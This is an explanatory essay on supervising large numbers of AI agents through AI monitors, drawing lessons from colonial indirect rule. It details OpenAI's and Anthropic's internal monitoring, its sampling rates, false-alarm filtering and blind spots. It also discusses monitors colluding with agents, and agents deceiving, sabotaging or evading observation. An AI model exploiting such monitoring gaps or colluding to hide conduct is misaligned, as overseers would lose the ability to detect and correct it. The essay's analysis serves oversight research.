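# Overseeing Many AI Instances Through AI Monitors: Lessons from Indirect Rule

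## Why a few people cannot watch many AI instances directly

Layered AI oversight is the use of AI systems to supervise other AI systems. The people in charge set the tasks and are responsible for the results, but the results come faster than anyone can read them, so AI monitors read the work and report whatever seems to need attention. Several empires faced a similar problem and ruled large populations through local chiefs and princes, whom a small foreign staff supervised and could remove. Historians call this indirect rule. Like the people overseeing AI, the foreign officials got most of their information from the intermediaries they supervised.

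### Models, instances and transcripts

A modern AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is a very large file of numbers that its developer produces through training. To use it, a company loads the file onto computer chips and supplies text for it to continue. One file can serve a great many jobs at once. Each job is done by an AI instance, which is one running copy of the model with its own task, memory and tools. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses almost the same unit for its counts, "one continuously running session" of a model.

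Copies of one model share the same training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) attributes differences between any two agents to the text in their context, the software around them and the underlying model. Agents that match on all three tend to behave alike. When 30 instances of one model started building a game at the same moment, 18 gave their code branch the same name.

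Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents. An instance with such tools works in a loop. The model writes text that includes a request to use a tool, such as to open a file or run a test. The surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next piece of text. The loop ends when the agent finishes the task or asks a question, or when a person interrupts.

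One of the tools can be another agent. The first agent writes a prompt describing part of the job, and the software starts a new instance (a sub-agent), which works from that prompt and returns a result. According to Anthropic, current agents work together efficiently in this way but do much worse when they have to treat one another as lasting peers. The first agent usually receives the result without the steps that led to it, so a person who reads only the first agent's output cannot see what the sub-agent tried, broke or skipped.

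The transcript, a running record of an instance's work, preserves those steps. It typically holds the standing instructions, the user's request, the model's written reasoning if the developer keeps it, each tool request and its result, any messages to other agents, and the final answer. A quick question produces a page of transcript, but an hour of programming can produce hundreds, many of them raw output from other programs. Each sub-agent also has its own transcript.

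### How much there is to watch

Ordinary companies report using few AI agents. Salesforce, which sells agent software, surveyed 1,050 IT leaders and found that their organisations used 12 agents on average. Techzine, a trade publication, gives the same figure for organisations with more than 1,000 employees and a projection of 20 by 2027. These figures most likely count each product, such as a customer-service assistant, as one agent, but one product may run as thousands of instances in a day.

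AI companies are much further along. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, the agents employees were directing interactively worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. This ratio understates the total because it leaves out groups of agents that run entirely on their own, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Output has also grown. *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first (Anthropic)* (Neely, 2026), citing the company's engineers, reports that Anthropic merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. Anthropic has somewhat over 3,500 employees, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so the September figure comes to eight or nine changes a day per employee,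 with lawyers and recruiters included in the average. At OpenAI, researchers' use of coding agents, measured by its price, is doubling roughly every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

A single project can now use many AI agents at once. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) described 1,000 agents, all running an early version of one model, that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A program can check a formal proof line by line, so nobody had to read the agents' work to learn whether the theorem held. Few tasks have such a checker, and even this one verifies only the proof, not what else the agents did while producing it. The team also ran under layered safety controls.

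Chip supply suggests that the number of AI instances will keep rising. Li and Bye estimated potential chip production from 2025 through 2027 and concluded that those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of top-tier agents at once, or about 1.9 billion with a cheaper model. These figures are upper limits, since data centres may open late and customers may not want that many agents.

How long agents work unattended varies widely. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, its programming agent, the median run from start to stop lasted about 45 seconds in the winter of 2025–26. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in about three months. By August 2026, the company's researchers were letting experimental groups of up to 80 agents run for 12 hours.

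People also become less likely to approve each action individually as they get used to the tool. Claude Code asks permission before each action unless the user turns the questions off. New users turned them off completely in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic took this as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be. But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or a correction (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons are steering the job, which is poor evidence that they were checking whether the agent kept within its bounds.

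Permission questions also slow the work down. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions at Anthropic waiting for a person. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, Hochstein (2026) objected that the company never discussed whether keeping agents busy matters to the business, and an idle agent does cost less than an idle engineer. Still, anyone with work to finish has a reason to remove the pauses, even though that is when a person checks what the agents are doing.

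### The reading-time calculation

Suppose that a company's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a day and that a person needs 20 minutes to read one. At an ordinary reading pace, 20 minutes is about 5,000 words, which is modest for an agent's working session. Then

100,000 × 20 minutes = 2,000,000 minutes ≈ 33,000 hours of reading a day.

If each person reads for eight hours a day, the company needs nearly 4,200 people who do nothing but read, and about 5,800 once they have weekends off. That is well above Anthropic's whole workforce. Even if they read faster, at five minutes a transcript, the job still takes more than 1,000 readers every day.

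The problem also arises when one person oversees only their own agents. Wilmers and colleagues estimated that non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their own agents produce. Hochstein explains that the estimate is based on the average number of tokens, or word fragments, per session. It therefore covers only the time needed to read the text, not the time needed to check whether it is right.

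Checking is the harder part. Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that oversight means little unless the overseer understands the system well enough to detect a failure. They also doubt the common remedy of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the system's actions before it takes them. If that person in effect only confirms what a machine has already decided, the process is still automated and only appears to have human oversight. Human involvement is also less common in harder work. On Anthropic's public service, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

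### Three ways out

Overseers who cannot read everything can read a sample, have machines filter the transcripts, or delegate the judgement itself.

Sampling lets people keep reading the work directly. A random 1% of the 100,000 transcripts is 1,000, which some 42 readers can get through in a day, at about 333 hours of reading in total. They can estimate well how often common faults occur, but they will miss most rare ones. If *k* of the day's transcripts contain something serious, the chance that the sample includes at least one is about 1 − 0.99^*k*. That chance is 1% for a single bad transcript and just under 10% for ten, and it reaches 95% only at about 300. Those odds are good enough for catching an occasional rude reply, but not for catching an agent that copies out customers' passwords once.

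Overseers can use the same hours better if a monitor filters the transcripts first. Suppose a monitor reads all 100,000 transcripts, ten of which are serious, and flags eight of those ten along with 1% of the harmless ones. People then read about 1,000 transcripts, as before, but find eight serious cases, whereas a random sample of that size would contain 0.1 on average. These error rates are invented, but filtering would keep its advantage even if the real ones were considerably worse. The drawback is that overseers judge the other 99,000 transcripts only by the fact that the monitor didn't flag them, and those include the two serious cases it missed.

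Delegation goes further, because the monitor's verdict is final. Anthropic used delegation in an experiment in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security holes. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which were real and new. In the run with the stronger of two models, the group found 266 vulnerabilities and produced 27 million tokens. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, one person would need around 1,350 hours to read that, or about eight months of full-time work.

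Filtering and delegation both put an intermediary between the overseers and the agents, which passes reports up and often orders down. Even a simple keyword filter is an intermediary, since it lets through only what its programmer thought to look for. An AI monitor can weigh context and catch things nobody listed in advance, so it is more useful, but its omissions are harder to predict. Research on oversight now relies on such intermediaries too. For the February study of Claude Code, Claude classified why users interrupted and scored the risk of nearly a million tool calls. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

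### Overseer, monitor and agent

Adding a monitor creates three roles. The overseers are the people responsible for what the AI instances do. The monitor is an AI system that reads the work of other AI systems and flags or reports what it finds. The agents do the work. Economists who study supervision call these roles principal, supervisor and agent. In their usual account, the principal cannot observe the agent's conduct and relies on a supervisor who sees more of it, and the supervisor's report is useful only if the supervisor has reason to tell the truth. The AI case is unusual because the monitor is itself an AI instance and may be a copy of the model it watches.

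Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. These are separate problems. Any literate employee could judge one customer-service chat, but not 100,000 of them. A long rewrite of a company's core software is a single piece of work, but it may be too difficult for anyone on the staff to assess. A monitor helps with volume because people can check some of its decisions to see how often it erred. When the work is too difficult, they may be unable to tell whether the monitor was right even after reading the transcript themselves. How well such supervision works is becoming a public question. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the oversight of agents as one of three things the company has begun to measure and publish.

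### Why indirect rule

Auditing, policing and factory supervision have the same triangular structure, but indirect rule is the closest comparison because a few officials were responsible for populations they could not visit, count or, often, speak to, and they could not govern at all without local rulers. In northern Nigeria, the British governed millions of people through emirs. The local rulers knew far more than the officials who supervised them, and the officials could dismiss a ruler much more easily than they could find out what he was doing. The arrangement lasted for decades in many places, so historians can compare what the officials believed with what was happening. The comparison concerns information and control and is not a defence of colonial rule, to which its subjects did not consent. It is also imperfect, because emirs had families, incomes and reputations to protect and AI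 monitors do not.

Three kinds of failure can leave overseers in charge of a system they no longer understand. Distortion occurs when information is lost, softened or falsified on its way up, as when a monitor summarizes a worrying transcript in a reassuring line. Capture occurs when an intermediary starts to serve its own interest, or another party's, instead of the overseers'. Collusion is coordination that hides something from the overseers, either between a monitor and the agents it watches or among the agents. It is the hardest of the three for overseers to notice, because a colluding monitor sends the same message as one with nothing to report.

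## How indirect rule worked

Indirect rule varied so much in practice that Lord Hailey, a retired official who surveyed Britain's African colonies for London, avoided the term as too imprecise. In most versions, though, the outside power recognised a ruler, then delegated work to him, reserved certain powers, let him draw an income and sent an official to watch him.

### From recognition to supervision

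Recognition was easiest where a king, emir or prince already governed, because the colonial government only had to confirm him in office. Elsewhere, officials had to find a chief or appoint one. *The Economic Legacies of the 'Thin White Line'* (Richens, 2009) quotes a 1935 report under which officers had to trace a people's history before reorganising its government, and then set up an authority that the people would "accept and obey now". Officials therefore depended on what local people told them about custom, and rivals for office had good reason to change those accounts to suit their claims. One official in the Gold Coast (now Ghana) complained that people knew little ancient tradition and that inventing new traditions had become common in the countryside.

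A recognised ruler collected taxes, kept order, judged disputes and supplied labourers, often by force, for roads and other public works. The share of court cases handled by customary courts gives a rough idea of how much was delegated. According to figures Richens takes from the sociologist Matthew Lange, these courts handled more than 90% of cases in Nigeria in 1955, but under 40% in the Gambia and in Southern Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe).

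The colonial government kept control of military force, relations with other states and the final say over who held office. In some places the ruler's subjects could remove him too. Hailey sent district officers a questionnaire in the late 1940s. According to the replies, two-thirds of the Native Authorities (the British term for recognised chiefs and, later, their councils) in the Gold Coast had at some time had a chief deposed by his own people. The replies from Kenya recorded no removals.

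Most intermediaries lived off the revenue they raised. In Nigeria, a local treasury sent part of the tax to the colonial government and spent the rest on the ruler, his officials and local services. Around 1948 the treasury of Zaria, a northern emirate, kept £74,000 in general tax and took in another £10,000 from a cattle tax and £5,000 in court fees. Chiefs in Nyasaland (now Malawi) did much worse, as their authorities received two pence of every six shillings of hut tax, or less than 3%.

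A British official supervised the ruler. He was usually called a resident at the court of an emir or prince, and a district officer at lower levels. He toured the area, checked accounts and court records, heard complaints and gave advice that the ruler could not safely ignore. Myerson (2019), in *State-Building Lessons from the British Empire*, describes these officials as a decentralised team of agents who specialised in local politics and had full powers to act on the spot. This independence left the central government dependent on its field officers as well as on the chiefs. Until the 1940s it had only fragmentary records of what the Native Authorities raised and spent. When London wanted a systematic comparison, it had to ask the district officers to fill in Hailey's questionnaire.

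### Emirs in northern Nigeria

Frederick Lugard became High Commissioner of Northern Nigeria in 1900. By 1903 his forces had conquered the Sokoto Caliphate, a large Muslim state made up of emirates. Lugard had few officials and little money, but the emirates already had judges, tax collectors and a chain of command from the emir to the village. He placed the British administration above this hierarchy and left most of the hierarchy in place. Emirs who submitted kept their thrones, while the British replaced several who had fought with relatives they preferred. The new taxes built on old ones, including the levy on cattle.

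The emirs lost their independence and control over external affairs, but many gained power at home. An emir who once worried about rivals and revolts now had a foreign army behind him, so he had less reason to keep his subjects content. The British needed very few people. Richens counts 187 administrators in the north in 1938, for a population of about 11.9 million. In 1937 the north had 885 police, compared with 1,439 in the less populous south. Richens reads the difference as a sign that the British relied more on coercion in the south and more on collaboration in the north.

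### Princes and residents in India

The British had used a similar arrangement in India for much longer. Iyer and Weir (2024), in *The Colonial Legacy in India*, report that the government recognised about 680 native states in 1910, some no bigger than a few villages and others covering almost 100,000 square miles. The states that the British had not annexed held 45% of the subcontinent's area and 23% of its people. The British Crown controlled their defence and foreign policy, limited the size of their armies, and regulated when and how they could communicate with one another or with other European powers. Within their borders, the princes had considerable freedom over public services and building.

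A large state usually had its own British resident, who lived in or near the capital, reported to the government of India and conveyed its wishes to the prince. One political agent might cover many small states. The limits on communication made it harder for princes to unite against the British. They also made the resident more important, since much of a prince's official contact with the outside world went through him.

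For a century, the heaviest sanction the British could impose on a princely state was annexation. The East India Company, which governed British India until 1858, took over states that failed to pay tribute, states whose rulers it accused of misrule and, between 1848 and 1856, states whose rulers died without a natural heir. Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and many princes helped the British put the revolt down. The Crown then took over from the Company, renounced further annexation and promised to recognise adopted heirs. It could still remove an individual prince, as it did in Baroda in 1875, but the state itself survived.

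### Warrant chiefs and the Women's War

The historian Adiele Afigbo objected that too much attention to northern Nigeria had distorted the general picture of indirect rule. He studied the south-east, where many Igbo and Ibibio communities made decisions through assemblies, elders and age groups, and had no single chief for the British to recognise. Officials created chiefs by giving selected men a warrant, a certificate that entitled them to sit on a native court and give orders in the government's name.

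In the African Economic History Network's *Continuity or Change?*, Carl Müller-Crepon writes that these warrant chiefs drew their power mainly from colonial decree. They owed their position to the district officer and had little need for their neighbours' approval. Afigbo's *The Warrant Chiefs* (1972) recounts that many took bribes, used the courts against their enemies and made people work for them. Villagers had no recognised way to dismiss them, and complaints to the district officer usually had to go through the court and its clerk.

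The British introduced a direct tax on men in the region in 1928. In late 1929, a warrant chief named Okugo began counting people and property at Oloko on a British officer's instructions, and local women concluded that the government meant to tax them too. They besieged his compound and demanded his cap of office. The British removed and imprisoned him, but the protest spread across two provinces. Tens of thousands of women took part in what became known as the Women's War. They attacked native courts and forced chiefs to give up their caps, and soldiers and police shot dead more than 50 women. The government then abandoned the warrant system and tried to build councils on older institutions.

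The women were pressing their own claims against a government that had taken power by force, so it would be wrong to call this a malfunction. The same is true of others who resisted colonial rule elsewhere. Indirect rule rested on conquest and made heavy use of forced labour. British officials kept few records of that labour, partly so that they could claim to be complying with international agreements. Honest chiefs and accurate reports would have made indirect rule run more smoothly, but no more legitimate. The comparison with AI oversight concerns only the structure of supervision. In that respect, the warrant chiefs show what can happen when the supervisors choose an intermediary, the governed cannot remove him, and most complaints reach the top only through people with something to hide.

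### The thin white line

Anthony Kirk-Greene, a historian and former colonial officer, called the small corps of European administrators in Africa the "thin white line". Richens counted these administrators again from official staff lists and found barely 3,000 for nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies in the late 1930s.

| Colony, about 1937 | Africans per European administrator |
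|---|---|
| French Congo | 5,843 |
| Belgian Congo | 15,084 |
| Kenya | 18,697 |
| Gold Coast | 39,219 |
| Uganda | 44,086 |
| Nigeria | 56,428 |
| Sudan | 60,643 |
| Niger | 203,076 |

The ratios are rough. One economist whom Richens quotes called calculations based on colonial population statistics "informed guesses", and the staff lists included men who were ill or on leave. Counts of officials also differ. Kirk-Greene gave 331 administrators for Nigeria in 1920, but Richens found 265 on the relevant list, which is more consistent with the counts for 1919 (239) and 1921 (288). Scholars had long repeated a ratio of one administrator to 35,000 people for the Belgian Congo, but that figure left out 412 European field agents. Including them cuts the number of people per administrator by more than half.

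Kirk-Greene thought the small British administration kept control largely because its members were confident and competent, and wrote that the district commissioner "was the government". Richens rejects this because Africans did most of the governing. A resident in northern Nigeria supervised an emir and the emir's senior officials, not each of the 64,000 people who made up his share of the population. Whether those few men did as he expected mattered much more than the size of the population.

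Staffing also depended on money. Each colony had to pay its own way, so when export revenue collapsed in the early 1930s, Nigeria and Kenya cut their administrators by about 15%, although their populations had not shrunk. In Richens's regressions, revenue alone explains only about a fifth of the variation in staffing between colonies. Adding the number of European settlers, the number of wage earners and a measure of profits sent abroad raises this to over 70%. Colonies that took land for settlers or pushed people into wage labour tended to have more administrators per head, most likely because those policies provoked more opposition.

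### When rulers chose to delegate

Gerring, Ziblatt and colleagues (2011), in *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule*, propose that the choice between direct and indirect rule depends heavily on how centralised the subordinate society already is. The more centralised it is, the more indirect the rule is likely to be. A conqueror can deal with the person at the head of a working hierarchy, but where there is no hierarchy, nobody can deliver everyone else's taxes or obedience.

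Müller-Crepon found this pattern in British Africa but not in French Africa. Indirect rule therefore required both suitable local institutions and a colonial power that chose to use them. In British colonies, areas that had been centralised before conquest had larger districts, fewer administrators and native treasuries with bigger budgets than other areas. In French colonies these differences were absent or reversed. About two-thirds of precolonial states under British rule kept an indigenous ruler throughout the colonial period, compared with about one-third under French rule.

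Richens's regressions seem to contradict this, because across some 30 colonies precolonial centralisation had no detectable effect on the number of administrators. But they use a single average for each colony, which hides differences within it, and they combine colonies from different empires. In Nigeria, for example, the north had about 65,000 people per administrator in 1912 and the south about 60,000. By 1938 the northern figure had barely changed, while the southern one had fallen to 45,000. The British may have added officials in the south because indirect rule worked badly there. The south was also richer, partly because of cocoa, though it was already sending money north.

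Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have recently faced the same choice. *On the Origins of Direct Rule* (Henn, Marchais and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs 249 episodes of control by such groups across 106 villages, lasting about four years on average. Although the groups had the guns, they often delegated to the village chief, who organised the collection of the head tax in 68% of episodes, administered justice in 23% and campaigned to win acceptance for the group in 25%.

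Henn and colleagues explain the choice with a standard model of supervision. A chief knows more than the armed group about what villagers can pay, and villagers are more willing to obey him. But he may side with them and hide what they have, so the group must reward him for honesty, which is expensive. Delegation is therefore worthwhile when the chief's advantage is large. The data fit this account. Groups delegated more to chiefs who had more power over the village, as measured by control of land, customary standing, management skill, charisma and reputed spiritual powers. They also delegated more when the chief shared the villagers' ethnicity, and less when he shared the group's, since he then had less of an advantage over the group.

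Delegation gave way to more direct rule as the groups gained experience. Chiefs still collected taxes for them, but the groups also began collecting tolls and taxes on mills and markets themselves, and they took over the courts. The chiefs campaigned for them less, probably because the groups no longer needed chiefs to introduce them. The evidence comes largely from what people remembered in 2015 about events as far back as 1990. However, the link between a chief's power and delegation also held when the researchers estimated that power from more objective facts, such as whether he was related to his predecessor. Spanish rule in Mexico also became more direct, over a much longer period. Spain first gave members of an elite the right to take taxes and labour from local people, an institution called the *encomienda*, and later replaced it with direct rule. Garfias and Sellars (2017) link the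 timing to population change, which affected both the threat of rebellion and the elite's incentive to resist.

An armed group could do without the chief once it knew the village. AI overseers may still need their monitors, because even overseers who know their agents well lack the time to read all the transcripts.

### Disciplining an intermediary

A ruler who cannot see what an intermediary does can usually see the results, such as a riot or a shortfall in tax. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) models how the ruler can use these results. In each period, the ruler either leaves the intermediary in charge or intervenes. An intermediary left in charge secretly decides whether to make an effort to prevent trouble, which lowers his payoff by η. A disturbance of some size then occurs. Effort makes a large disturbance less likely but does not rule it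 out, so the ruler cannot tell negligence from bad luck. If the ruler intervenes, he also chooses how much force to use, and more force harms both sides more. Neither side can commit to future actions.

If the two dealt with each other only once, the intermediary would make no effort and the ruler would take over with as little force as possible. Repeated dealing allows something better. In simplified form, ignoring the delay before any punishment, the intermediary makes the effort if

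η ≤ (*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *L*,

where *q*₀ is the chance of a disturbance large enough to trigger intervention when he makes no effort, *q*₁ is the chance when he does, and *L* is what the intervention costs him. Suppose that the chances are 30% and 10% and that effort costs him one unit. The intervention must then cost him at least five units.

With that threat in place, the intermediary makes the effort, but a large disturbance still occurs in 10% of periods. The ruler then punishes him even though he did his job, because he would stop making the effort if disturbances went unpunished. Costly interventions therefore recur even when both sides follow the best available arrangement.

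The interventions are also temporary. A ruler who could commit himself in advance would threaten permanent intervention, because that gives the strongest incentive. But intervention hurts him too, so he will carry it out only if he expects cooperation afterwards, and the harsher it is, the sooner cooperation must resume. Beyond a certain point, using more force makes the total punishment milder because it has to be much shorter. The best credible threat is the combination of force and duration that hurts the intermediary most overall.

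In Padró i Miquel and Yared's model, the ruler intervenes with more force when disturbances harm him more, when force becomes easier for him to use, or when effort becomes harder for the intermediary. Only the last of these also makes interventions more frequent. Their examples are the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars, which illustrate the pattern but do not test whether the model explains it better than anger or miscalculation would.

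The simplified condition also shows that better information allows a smaller penalty. If the ruler could observe something that distinguished effort from neglect more clearly, raising the gap between the two chances from 20 to 50 percentage points, the penalty could be two units instead of five. Overseers who judge an AI monitor only by whether a serious incident occurs are in the ruler's original position. They will sometimes blame a good monitor for bad luck and, since serious incidents are rare, will more often credit a poor one for a month without any.

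### Long-run effects

Economists have tried to measure the lasting effects of indirect rule. Their studies compare different forms of colonial rule with each other rather than with self-government, and the results conflict.

A simple comparison of directly and indirectly ruled areas of India is misleading because the British tended to annex the better farmland. Iyer (2010), in *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India*, avoided this problem by using the East India Company's annexations of heirless states between 1848 and 1856. Whether a ruler left a son in those years had little to do with the quality of his land. Of the 20 districts where a ruler died without one, 16 came under direct British rule. Iyer estimated the effect of direct rule by comparing these districts with other areas that the British had not annexed by 1847.

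Compared with indirect rule, direct rule reduced the share of villages with a middle school in 1991 by about 9 percentage points and the share with a road by about 20, according to Iyer and Weir's reconstruction of the results. Iyer concluded that the quality of government in the colonial period had lasting effects, though these later faded. By 2001, Iyer and Weir found no statistically significant gap in schools, health centres or roads, but their estimates were still about 8 points for middle schools and 10 for roads, and reached zero only in 2011. They credit government programmes aimed at places with fewer facilities, but did not test the programmes separately.

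Evidence on other outcomes in India is mixed. Kundu and Vats (2021) found investment 8–10% lower in directly ruled areas, but Iyer and Weir cite other work that found more private investment and less land and caste inequality there. Direct rule could also involve intermediaries, as in Bengal, where the British collected taxes through landlords.

In Africa, Richens found nearly the opposite of Iyer's result. Colonies with more administrators per head grew faster after independence, especially where precolonial political systems were decentralised. Richens argues that indirect rule made people compete for land and office through political connections. Custom obliged chiefs to fight land cases until they could borrow no more, farmers ultimately paid for this, and families bought social standing with money they might have invested. Richens controlled for several other differences between colonies,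 but the causal claim is weaker than Iyer's because it could not rely on accidents of succession, as Iyer's did.

The two findings may be compatible, because the intermediaries were different. Indian princes governed states that already existed, and Müller-Crepon finds that indirect rule through established African institutions also did comparatively well. In British Africa, education rose more with the land's suitability for cash crops in centralised areas than in areas without centralised institutions, probably because local governments in the centralised areas were better able to tax the crops and had to provide something in return. The association Richens finds is strongest in decentralised societies, where officials more often had to invent the chiefs they ruled through.

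## How AI monitors are placed between agents and people

A British resident in northern Nigeria left most decisions to the emir and kept a few for himself. AI companies also have to divide decisions between monitors and people. Researchers proposed ways to do this years before there were many agents to watch.

### Proposals from 2018

*Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The developer then trains a new model to produce the combined answer directly, and copies of that model help the person with harder questions. If every question splits into ten, then after three rounds a single answer replaces about 1,000 smaller ones that nobody reads. The person still decides how to divide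 each question and combine the answers. The first experiments used algorithmic puzzles, with a program instead of a person, so they did not show whether people can do this well.

In recursive reward modelling, people compare pieces of AI work, a second model learns to predict which they would prefer, and the developer trains an agent to score well on those predictions. When the work becomes too hard for people to compare unaided, agents trained earlier in the same way help them. *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of designing a computer chip. Helper agents would test each design's speed, heat and security, and a person would choose between designs using those results without checking them.

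In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie. The debaters can also narrow a dispute until it is small enough for the judge to check. Suppose they disagree about the result of a 1,000-step calculation. Each states the value they expect at the halfway point, which shows whether their disagreement begins in the first half or the second. After ten such halvings, the judge has one step to check. Narrowing works less well for questions such as whether a plan is wise, because the disagreement may not depend on any single step.

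All of these were mainly methods for training AI systems. A monitor applies the same division of labour to systems already at work.

### Company plans in 2025

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) proposes amplified oversight, which aims for a verdict as close as possible to the one a person would give if they understood everything behind the AI's output. AI systems criticise or debate the output, and people judge the points they raise. The plan if training fails is to treat the model like an employee the company does not fully trust, limiting its access and monitoring what it does.

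Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) recommends research on recursive oversight, in which AI systems help people oversee other AI systems. Anthropic also built a simpler hierarchy to detect abuse of computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. A model summarised each interaction and then summarised the summaries, which gave reviewers an overview of how people were using the feature. The reviewers decided what counted as abuse, but the summaries largely determined which interactions they looked at.

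### OpenAI's coding agents

OpenAI described a working system in March 2026. Its employees used AI agents to write code, and a monitor read the transcripts after the agents had acted. The monitor ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, and saw everything the agent had seen and done, including its written reasoning. It gave each case a severity level, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes. OpenAI said the system covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic.

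In five months the system read tens of millions of records of agent runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations raised a moderate alert, and OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed them. Many came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rarer and more serious problems such as coherent scheming.

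If the total was 20 million, one trajectory in 20,000 raised a moderate alert, or six or seven a day. One person could read these in a little over two hours, at 20 minutes each. So few alerts could mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehaviour. As evidence against the second possibility, OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

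### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic monitors its own staff's agents too, but reads only a sample of much of the traffic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes two monitors. One runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the agent wrote. The other runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompt, which for an agent usually includes its instructions and the transcript so far. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the sampling rates by type of traffic:

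| Internal traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Opus 4.6 | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Opus 4.6 | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have a real impact, from the most common coding software | Opus 4.8 | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Opus 4.8 | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Opus 4.8 | 0.02%, not consistently |

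Opus 4.8 also reads whatever Opus 4.6 flags. Altogether it sees roughly half the text that passes through agent software, by ai.rud.is's account.

If 11 separate calls to the model contain something bad, a 25% sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one, while a 0.2% sample would need about 1,500 such calls to reach 95%. Problems in long runs are more likely to be sampled than problems in short ones, because an agent that calls the model 100 times has an 18% chance of appearing at least once in a 0.2% sample, and a late call usually includes the earlier steps. The monitor must then recognise the problem in the calls it sees.

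The monitors look for deception of users, sabotage of the assigned task, weakened security and attempts to make agents harder to observe (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Both monitors are weaker than Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, so this is a form of nested oversight, and its success depends heavily on how far apart the models are in capability. OpenAI avoids that gap by using its strongest model as the monitor, but the monitor may then be a copy of the agent it is watching.

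Before a person sees any flagged transcripts, a second stage removes common kinds of false alarm, and a tool summarises the remaining cases in layers, much as in the computer-use system, to highlight the most worrying. Researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week, all selected by these automated systems. They decide whether each case is serious and pass some on for further investigation.

### Why one filter is not enough

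Serious misbehaviour is rare, so even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 10 million transcripts are bad, and that a monitor catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It then flags

100 × 90% = 90 bad transcripts, and

9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000 harmless ones.

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct. In general, the share of correct flags is

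*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the share of transcripts that are bad, *c* is the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. When *b* is very small, the result depends mostly on how *b* compares with *f*. Here harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 100,000 to one, so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 swamps the true flags. Catching all 100 bad transcripts instead of 90 would hardly change the proportion.

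People reading 50 transcripts a week would need almost four years to read all the flagged ones. A second filter would have to discard 9,910 of the 10,000 false flags, without losing any true ones, for half of the remaining flags to be correct.

Anthropic's second stage did better than that on false alarms, which it cut by a factor of about 185. But according to thezvi, it also discarded most of the true hits in two cases. If the second filter in the example cuts false alarms by the same factor, what people find depends on how many of the true flags it keeps:

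| Stage | Bad transcripts | Harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the monitor | 90 | 10,000 |
| After a second filter that keeps 90% of true flags | 81 | 54 |
| After a second filter that keeps 40% of true flags | 36 | 54 |

In the last row, 40% of the remaining flags are correct. The people reading them would probably be pleased with that rate, but they would have no direct sign that 64 bad transcripts had already been missed or discarded. If the 10 million transcripts were one week's work and people read 50 of the remaining 90 at random, they would find 20 bad ones. Of the other 80, the monitor would have missed 10, the second filter would have discarded 54, and 16 would still be in the queue. A tool that put the worst cases first could improve on this if it ranked them correctly.

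These losses matter less if they are random, as thezvi points out. If every bad transcript has a 20% chance of reaching a person, a fault that occurs in ten separate transcripts has an 89% chance of reaching a person at least once. But if the second filter treats that kind of transcript as a common false alarm, the fault can recur thousands of times without anyone seeing it.

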